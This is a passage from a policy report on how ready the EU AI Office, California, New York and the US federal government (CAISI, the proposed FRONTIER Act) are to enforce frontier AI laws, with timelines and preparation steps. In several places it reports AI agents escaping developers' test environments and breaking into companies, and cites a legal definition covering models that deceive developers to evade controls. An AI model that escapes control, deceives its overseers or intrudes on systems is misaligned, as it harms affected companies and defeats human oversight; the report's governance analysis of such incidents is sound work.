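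The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each information request restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years. A small office can therefore work on the case slowly without running out of time. But if the lawyers are right about the exclusion, more staff would not help, because the act would not apply to a dangerous model until its maker released it. The FDA's testing rules of 1963 covered the period before sale, when doctors first gave a drug to people. European lawmakers mostly assumed that the danger starts when a model goes on the market, but the agents did their damage before then.

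### California and New York

California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Illinois lawmakers have since written their own measure, SB 315. The California and New York laws require much less of state governments than the AI Act requires of the Commission.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The office collects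 reports and, from 2027, must publish a yearly summary without company names, but it doesn't approve models or judge companies' plans. California could therefore start the law within about three months. However, NHTSA's experience with carmakers' data suggests the state will learn little from the reports unless it has someone who can interpret them.

SB 53's definition of an incident limits the law more than the size of the office does. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that broke into several companies without hurting anyone would not qualify on that ground. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute each of those conditions. The breaches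 that officials in Brussels have been dealing with since the summer might not be reportable in California, where both companies have their headquarters.

New York has allowed more time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. That looks like a sensible choice, because since 2017 the department has required the banks and insurers it regulates to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, so it knows how to receive such reports and chase missing ones. It has no comparable experience of judging AI models, and nobody can test the new office before the duties begin. Congress could still preempt both state laws.

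### Time to prepare, and how Europe used it

A lack of capacity held back the high-risk part of the European act far more than the part about frontier models. The standards and most of the national authorities were missing, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules. For frontier models, the AI Office had enough people to send questions and read the answers, and the breadth of the research exclusion now matters more than the number of staff. The shortage of staff does limit how many problems the office can pursue at once. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the office shouldn't base its priorities on headlines and should also look at threats to fundamental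 rights. Both concerns are reasonable, but an office of this size probably can't address both while it investigates OpenAI and Anthropic.

Political pressure from the United States may also slow the office. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. A first fine on an American AI company would invite the same reaction, even if the office had prepared its case well.

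Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine them for the first year. The delay helped, because the office used it for regular technical talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risk. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still prefers these talks and uses its formal powers when they fall short. An agency with no legal powers would have found it harder to get companies to talk, and companies might have been less open if they could have been fined from the first day.

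The office used the gap less well to prepare itself. The scientific panel, the procedural rules and the lead scientific adviser all arrived in the last nine weeks before enforcement, and funding for the 38 extra staff had not arrived. On the same schedule, an enforcement date a year earlier would have meant starting without any of them. But the office might have finished them sooner, since it seems to have timed the work to the deadline.

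## How ready is the US government to carry out a frontier AI law?

The United States has no federal law on frontier models and no agency that can regulate them, but the government employs a small group of people who test them. Few of the agencies in the earlier cases had such staff when their laws passed. The FDA had drug reviewers in 1962, but unlike the government's AI testers, they could keep a product off the market until they were satisfied.

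### CAISI at the end of 2026

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The House bills that mention the office call it CAISI.

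CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It also tests foreign models and, in theory, coordinates other agencies' work on AI risk, but no statute gives it any of these tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024, followed later by Google, Microsoft and xAI. Many people in Washington rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in the government, but nobody has a legal duty to act on what they find, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains.

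Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. In 2026 it has about $15 million, because it also borrowed $10 million from a federal technology fund to use over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much, according to Transformer, and about eight times CAISI's regular $10 million, according to ABC News, which both imply a budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. It had about 250 people in autumn 2025. If that number hasn't changed, CAISI has about 80 at most, roughly as many as the two teams in Brussels that deal with AI models.

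CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, reportedly in part because it disliked Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was still doing both jobs in early November. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who led CAISI's safety work, also left in the summer.

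The public can no longer see what CAISI finds. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why. NHTSA has had trouble with defect reports, but it does publish the results of its crash tests.

The British institute appears to find more weaknesses than CAISI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their latest models that summer listed several that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. That may reflect the difference in size, but the ban on publishing could also have kept CAISI's findings out of the reports.

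Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

### Two models off the market

CAISI had little influence in June 2026, when the government made its most drastic decision about a frontier model. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, using export controls, which normally restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

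CAISI is part of the department that issued the controls. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline, and Fall, then still its director, was briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, neither had much effect on the outcome, which depended on who had influence with the president. Those competing for that influence included former White House AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence.

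The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

This account comes mostly from people who spoke privately, and officials may have given the tests more weight than outsiders could see. But no law required officials to wait for the tests or explain how they had used them. In the General Motors case, NHTSA had the key report, but nobody there understood it. CAISI's experts probably understood their findings, but they had no formal part in the decision.

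### The case for voluntary cooperation

President Trump signed an executive order in June that relied mainly on cooperation with companies. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order told several agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, where AI developers and critical infrastructure operators could voluntarily coordinate fixes. It also gave the government's personnel office until August 1 to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. The administration was working on voluntary standards for AI models, and Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role. The administration has not published a testing framework.

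In September, after the reports of escaped agents, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He also ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Soon after meeting company leaders, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

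The White House says its aim is "continued U.S. leadership" in AI. Voluntary cooperation is also practical for a government with few specialists, because it can begin at once, without a rule or new funding from Congress, and companies may speak more freely to an office that cannot fine them, as they seem to have done at first in Brussels.

The White House has not said how it will check whether companies keep to the pact. If the documents a company volunteers fall short, the EU's AI Office can send a formal request, but CAISI cannot. Developers in Europe also knew that the power to fine them was coming.

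Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

### From $100 million to nothing

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. It would have made CAISI a regulator, moved it out of NIST and given it money and hiring powers. The sponsors wanted to turn the best state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

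In return, the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws aimed at AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Transformer reports that the clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

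The sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million, twice CAISI's regular budget. Some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule kept the bill below a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

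Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with a legal basis, CAISI could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A legal basis would also make the office harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not necessarily have saved Burns's job or kept the reports public.

The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered other departments, because the main mission of the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience, while the State and War departments have expertise in diplomacy and military uses of AI.

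Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has a narrower effect on states than the June draft and makes several stricter demands on companies, but it provides far less for the office that would carry it out. The table compares the June draft, as summarized by Rep. Trahan's office, with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

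| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | CAISI, under a director whom the commerce secretary appoints | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the secretary appoints |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029, plus fees from verifiers and large developers | No authorization; fees only to cover the cost of registering developers |
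| Hiring | Special powers to hire technical experts and pay them above the normal federal scale | None |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
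| State laws | Blocks laws on AI model development for three years | Blocks laws on disclosing, auditing and reporting catastrophic risks, with no end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protects them from retaliation | No protection |

The FRONTIER Act would create the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, and it never mentions CAISI. The sponsors may have preferred a new office because CAISI had just lost its director, and the House ceiling on spending may help explain why the bill provides no money. As crisis statutes often do, the bill would assign duties to an office that has no staff or funds. The sponsors revised the bill on November 19, and estimates based on the July text would change if the revision altered its funding, deadlines or preemption clause.

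The two bills would also work badly together. If Congress passed both as they stood in the summer, CAISI would have the experts, the testing agreements and the $20 million, but the new Under Secretary would have to write the rules.

Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, values its focus on a handful of companies. A statement in the release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week as the kind of incident that shouldn't stay secret. Trahan has said Congress is "in a race against the clock" and should act before the next major incident, according to Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases.

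Some earlier critics changed their minds. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted improvements. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also supports it.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, objects to the bill's preemption of state laws and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that any employee could report an incident confidentially to the new office but would have no protection against being fired for it.

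### A legal way to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised decisions like the one in June with a procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

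A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it with new findings. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

No other official, not even the president, could use any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Repeating the June controls might therefore be unlawful unless officials gave a different reason, such as ordinary national security.

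The experts' role would still be weak. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule the advice. A final order would need a technical assessment only if the secretary had published methods for making one, so the department could avoid the requirement by publishing none. The department has stopped its own testers from publishing.

The bill would go further than the EU AI Act in one respect. It covers internal use of a model, and any loss of control counts as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt. Breaches like those of July 2026 would probably be reportable under the bill, but might not be under California's law. A company might still argue that the bill doesn't cover a model in testing, because it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce.

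### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the detailed checking to independent verification organizations. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It also sorts developers by size, and only the very largest would need a licensed verifier.

A developer would choose a verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes were good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The next tier of developers, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years,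 would hire an ordinary auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety plans.

The arrangement is better designed than the one between the FAA and Boeing, in which Boeing employed the people who checked its planes. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and would lose its license if that changed. It could also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. GAO would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

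The company would still choose its verifier and probably pay the fees. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proves willful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms might accept work in which one mistake could lead to claims for billions of dollars. But the protection also gives them less reason to be careful, so licensing has to do more to ensure that they are.

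Using verifiers means the government needs fewer people, but they must be just as expert. Before issuing a license, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate. The test for a model is whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. DHS inspectors struggled for years with the easier question of whether a chemical plant had enough fences and guards. To help with these judgments, the bill lets the office call on panels of outside experts.

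### Five duties in 180 days

The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days from the president's signature to complete three regulations and set up two confidential channels for reports. The table compares each of these five jobs with the closest earlier case.

| Duty due by day 180 | Closest earlier case | Time taken | Achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on what developers' safety frameworks must contain | First federal car safety standards, 1967 | 144 days, by adapting existing standards | Only as an interim final rule, with staff already in place |
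| Rule on licensing and overseeing verifiers | Chemical plant security rule, 2007 | 6 months for the rule, but no approved plans more than 5 years after the law | No, or only on paper |
| Rule on which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties | SEC rule on shareholder forums | About 8 months at an established agency | Only as an interim final rule |
| Channel for reporting critical safety incidents | California's frontier AI law | About 3 months | Yes |
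| Channel for large developers' reports on catastrophic risks | California's frontier AI law | About 3 months | Yes |

The two reporting channels are the easiest to set up because the bill calls for a "mechanism" rather than a regulation, so the office could skip the proposal and comment period. A form that ten or more companies or people must fill in normally needs White House approval, which can take months, but agencies can request emergency clearance. CISA already runs an incident form and could lend its system. Reading the reports would take more work because the Under Secretary must review every one that developers submit. These include summaries, normally sent every three months, of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models.

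The three rules would have to follow ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. By the earlier estimates, no agency could publish even one such rule by day 180, and only an agency that already had staff could issue an interim final rule by then. The bill doesn't rule out an interim final rule, because the procedure it cites contains the "good cause" exception. But Rep. Trahan's office describes the power as "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority", and a company challenging a hurried rule in court would surely cite that description.

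Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation under the bill, so the appointment would take less time than usual. The commerce secretary could also assign CAISI's staff to the new office, which would bring its pace closer to an established agency's. But CAISI has little experience writing binding rules, its staff could not easily write three at once, and neither the faster appointment nor the reassignment would provide money to hire more people.

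If the office had to choose, it could finish the framework rule first. The bill already lists nine topics that each framework must cover, large developers publish frameworks under California's law, and the EU's code of practice has a chapter on them. Copying these would repeat what OSHA did in 1971, when it borrowed existing limits. But the bill requires the Under Secretary to review the rule every year, and OSHA's borrowed limits never had that safeguard.

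The rule on modifications would be shorter but harder to borrow from existing rules. It has to define how large an update must be to require a new safety report, and companies update their models constantly. The text the office would be interpreting also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, which are numbered.

The licensing rule should come last, because a rushed version would do the most damage. It must cover conflicts of interest, testing methods, trade secrets and the grounds for revoking a license. An office could publish a rule by day 180, as DHS did for chemical plants, and then have nobody who could tell a good applicant from a bad one.

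### The gap between state and federal law

The preemption clause has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. No state could then adopt or enforce a law that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosing, auditing or reporting catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

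The federal duties would start later. The next table shows how many days after signing they would start if the office met its deadline, and if the licensing rule instead took 617 days, the estimate given earlier for a new agency.

| What changes | If the office is on time | If the licensing rule takes 617 days |
|---|---|---|
| States can no longer enforce their laws on these subjects | Day 0 | Day 0 |
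| Companies can report incidents to the Commerce Department | Day 180 | Day 180, with a borrowed system |
| Large developers must have a published framework, an outside auditor and a registration | Day 365 | Day 365 |
| Licensing rule takes effect | Day 210 | Day 647 |
| Largest developers must have hired a licensed verifier | Day 575 or later | Day 1,012 or later |

In the best case, California would stop receiving incident reports about six months before the federal government had to be ready to receive them. Verification could start nearly three years after the law is enacted, but the date in the last row assumes that the office licenses its first verifier on the day its rule takes effect. The largest developers have a year from that first license to hire a verifier, so a delay in licensing would also delay their duty to hire one. The bill doesn't limit that delay, just as the 1976 law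 didn't limit the exemption for old medical devices.

States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the law. But the Under Secretary may write the rules for opting in and does not have to, and the bill sets no deadline, so the attorneys general's role could also be delayed.

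There is a good case for a single national law, since companies would otherwise have to follow several sets of rules, with a different reporting deadline in each state. The FRONTIER Act also defines an incident more broadly than California's law does, so people would be better protected once the federal system was working. The risk is that the state laws would be displaced before then. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also calls it "a bold bet" to displace them when the federal version might not survive legal review.

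### The clock on this Congress

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The escaped agents drew a great deal of attention but did not lead to a federal law, which fits Birkland's finding that a shock does not guarantee one.

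This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed will expire. Control of Congress changes at the same time, so new leaders will decide which AI bills get a hearing. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties, which should help its chances if they reintroduce it. Transformer suggested in the summer that lawmakers might reconsider moving CAISI out of NIST and letting it license verifiers after the midterms. Bullock expects interest in strengthening CAISI to rise suddenly when "some scary thing happens", and Congress would then be legislating in the same conditions that produced most of the laws described earlier.

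Trump will still be president after January, so a new law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He would also control the department that had to carry it out.

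## What should be built before a crisis, and in what order?

If Congress passes a frontier AI law after an alarming incident, the office that carries it out will need people, information and rules immediately. Think tanks, advocacy groups and AI companies have proposed ways to prepare it. The government could pay for a larger testing staff, grant special hiring and pay powers, and keep outside experts on call. Companies could start reporting to the office before it has any power to restrict them. The office could draft its rules and accredit outside auditors early. Congress could also write the law so that duties start only when the office is ready, and require a review of the results.

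Staff should come first, because nearly all the other preparations depend on people in government who understand the models, and those people take the longest to find and train. Broad power to approve or block models should come last, although there is a good case for granting a narrow emergency power sooner.

### A testing staff with steady money

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science and technology policy, estimates that a "limited" CAISI could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for $26 million a year. For $84 million, an "equipped" one could do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan asks of it. About $52 million of the $84 million would go to CAISI's four main lines of work, with nearly half of that going to developing tests and standards. At the institute's figure of $350,000 a year per employee, including overheads, the $52 million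 would pay for about 150 people.

The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million for CAISI, up from about $15 million in 2026, but the House bill on CAISI would authorize only $20 million. More funding has wide support. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, including a software trade association, asked House appropriators for an increase. OpenAI's June blueprint also calls for a stronger CAISI as the government's main evaluator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

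If Congress does nothing, the Commerce Department could shift money from NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. The Institute for Progress thinks leaders can redirect roughly 70 percent of it. Other agencies could also buy tests from CAISI, which would bring in little money but give the agencies that relied on the tests a reason to defend the office.

CAISI needs such allies because governments can easily cut or ignore an office that has no legal mandate. Officials gave its tests little weight in June 2026 and then stopped it from publishing. More money would not have changed either decision. Still, a later law can give existing staff new powers on the day it takes effect, while new staff take years to learn the work well. DHS had spent about $442 million on chemical plant security by 2012, the year it approved its first plans. An equipped CAISI would cost about that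 much over five years.

Skills that staff learn now could also go out of date. Tests will probably need frequent updates, since companies replace their best models every few months. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects to update tests perhaps every quarter, at least at first. The Institute for Progress assumes that many tests will run for years without major changes, which is probably less realistic. The budget should allow for continual rebuilding of tests.

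Some skills stay useful longer, such as designing tests that a model cannot pass by memorizing answers, or handling dangerous results securely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments can more easily define what they need to be able to do in many possible futures than rank the risks. But general competence has limits, as the FDA found when its knowledge of drugs did not prepare it for medical devices.

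### Better pay, and experts on call

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) identifies barriers including slow hiring and low pay. The institute, which is close to the Trump administration, wants Congress to create a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" hiring authority. The chip program's power to hire 25 specialists outside the civil-service rules is a precedent. Raising the pay of 25 senior people from about $195,000, the ordinary federal ceiling, to $500,000 would cost less than $8 million a year before overheads. The higher salary would still be well below what leading AI companies pay.

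Special hiring powers alone would not staff an agency quickly. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). Secret clearances typically take several months more, and the highest clearances take from six months to over a year. Many clearances are open only to US citizens, which excludes a large share of the AI experts in the country.

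The same report, which the institute wrote with two other research groups, proposes a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods in an emergency. This would cost far less than employing hundreds of experts permanently, and their knowledge would stay current because they would still be working on the latest models.

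The idea has had a mixed history. A commission that Congress set up to study AI had earlier urged a digital reserve corps, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. In 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts, Americans for Responsible Innovation reports. A Washington Examiner headline, *Will Trump’s AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, reflects doubt about the new reserve.

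Experts on loan from AI companies would have conflicts of interest. Many own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. Their employers may also refuse to release them in a crisis, when the companies need them too. A sensible rule would let company staff help with tasks such as tracing stolen model weights, but bar them from judging models made by their employer or its competitors. Permanent staff, academics and nonprofit researchers would have to judge those models, so a reserve of company experts could add to a testing office but not replace it.

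### Information before restriction

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend heavily on being able to regulate it well later. Companies would first publish their safety policies and send the government more sensitive details, such as the results of internal tests. Auditors would then check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them.

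The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Voluntary reporting is a weaker substitute. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, expects it to become insufficient as companies have more to lose from being open. The AI Office in Brussels has already had to supplement voluntary reports with formal requests. The problem is international. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries, finds that incident reporting and emergency response lag behind the creation of institutions.

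The government's main expense would be experts to read the reports, whom NHTSA lacked in the General Motors case. Starting early would give the office time to learn what an ordinary report looks like. Winter and Bullock also propose protecting employees who warn the government about serious risks, which costs almost nothing and does not depend on the company noticing or admitting a problem.

A government that can only ask questions has no lawful, orderly way to stop a dangerous model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks led officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026. Congress could avoid that by granting a narrow emergency power along with the reporting duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes letting the government intervene when existing standards are inadequate for an imminent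 threat, with prompt review by a court. A general power to approve every model before release would require far more judgment, so Congress should wait to grant it until the office has read reports and tested models for a few years. A dangerous model could come out in the meantime, and the emergency power would only partly protect against that.

### Draft rules and trained auditors

An office cannot formally propose a rule until Congress gives it the power to make one, but its staff can draft one and publish it as voluntary guidance. Most of the cost is paying a few lawyers and analysts. The work before the proposal is often the longest part of a rulemaking, so starting early saves the most time there, as it did for the FDA in 1962.

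The law that passes may not match the draft. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that apply only when a stated condition occurs, such as a model reaching a certain level of ability. They would also let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system.

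The government can build on work already under way. In June 2026 a committee accredited by ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the United States, invited people to help write a consensus standard for managing frontier AI risk (ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)). CAISI's staff should take part so that, unlike OSHA's staff in 1971, they know the reasons behind the text.

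Outside auditors need a written standard too. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that California registered inspectors in September 2026 but asks what they would inspect against. CAISI could begin with a voluntary trial, giving several would-be auditors a model in which its own testers had planted flaws and comparing what they found. Companies would pay for the audits, and the government would pay for the staff who judge the auditors. Without those staff, the government would depend on auditors as much as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees.

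A permanent office may come to favor more regulation because regulation gives it more to do. The opposite danger, capture by industry, may be greater here because the largest companies have the most contact with the testers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials had previewed the framework to large companies but largely left out open-source developers. Publishing drafts would help with both problems, since outsiders could object to rules that were too strict or that suited only the biggest developers.

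### Start dates and reviews

Congress usually picks the date on which a law's duties begin without knowing whether the agency will be ready. It could instead have each duty begin when someone certifies that the agency has the staff, rule and procedures it needs. The European Commission proposed something similar for its high-risk AI rules in 2025, though the EU settled on fixed dates. Certification costs very little, and it would have kept states from having to buy voting machines before federal standards for them existed.

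It could also delay a duty indefinitely, much as CIRCIA's reporting duties are still on hold until there is a final rule. An agency should therefore not certify its own readiness. GAO could do that instead, and the law could set a final date on which a simple version of the duty begins even if the office is late. Congress could tie preemption to the same certificate, so that the laws in California and New York stayed in force until the federal office could take over. That would remove the gap in the FRONTIER Act, but AI companies would have to follow two sets of rules for longer.

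The two scheduled reviews suggested earlier for crisis laws, one of staffing and one of the law itself, would also suit an AI law. The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint could hinder the second review, because its standards could never fall below a level already set. That rule protects the public from lobbying, but it might make a mistaken standard as hard to drop as OSHA's old exposure limits were to tighten.

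### Which to build first

The table lists the proposals in a suggested order. The times and some of the costs are rough estimates based on the cases and hiring figures above.

| Step | Yearly cost to the government | Time to build | What it needs first | Useful without a frontier AI law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and pay powers | Under $8 million for 25 senior experts | Months | Approval from Congress or the personnel office | Yes |
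| Testing staff | $26 million to $84 million | 2 to 3 years | Steady money | Yes |
| Duty to give information | Mostly readers' pay | 3 to 6 months | A short law and staff who can read reports | It is a small law itself |
| Reserve of experts | Low until called up | 1 to 2 years, mostly for clearances | Staff to direct them | Yes |
| Draft rules | A few salaries | About a year | Staff, and ideally reports | Partly, as guidance |
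| Accredited auditors | Low, as companies pay for audits | 1 to 2 years | A written standard and staff | Yes, as a voluntary scheme |
| Certified start dates and reviews | Very low | None | The law itself | No |
| General power to approve models | High | Several years | All the steps above except the reserve | No |

Hiring powers should come before the staff because they make every later recruit easier to get. The staff take longest to build, since the chemical plant office and BARDA both needed years before they did their jobs well. The reserve and the information duty could go ahead at the same time, but officials should not launch the reserve alone just because it is cheap and sounds impressive.

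### One law, two calendars

Suppose that an AI agent causes a serious blackout and Congress passes a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents, meet safety standards that a federal office will set by rule, and hire auditors that the office has accredited. The calendars below start on the day the president signs the law. They use the same lengths for White House reviews, public comment and revision as the earlier estimate of 617 days for a new agency.

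The unprepared office waits 120 days for funding and a head, then takes 101 days to hire its first specialists, which is near the fast end of the range for expedited hiring. Those specialists then wait another 180 days for top-level clearances. The office needs 90 days to draft each rule, and it borrows another agency's form for incident reports.

The prepared office already has a head, funding, specialists with security clearances and a form that companies have been using voluntarily. It also has two draft rules and needs 30 days to adapt each to the new law. In both offices, one team writes and revises the rules, so it works on one rule at a time. Rules take effect 30 days after publication, and the office then takes 90 days to accredit its first auditor.

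| Milestone | Unprepared office (day) | Prepared office (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Money and a head in place | 120 | 0 |
| Incident reports begin | 180 | 30 |
| First specialists at work | 221 | 0 |
| First specialists with top-level clearance | 401 | 0 |
| Safety rule proposed | 389 | 108 |
| Safety rule published | 617 | 336 |
| Auditor rule published | 707 | 426 |
| First auditor accredited | 827 | 546 |

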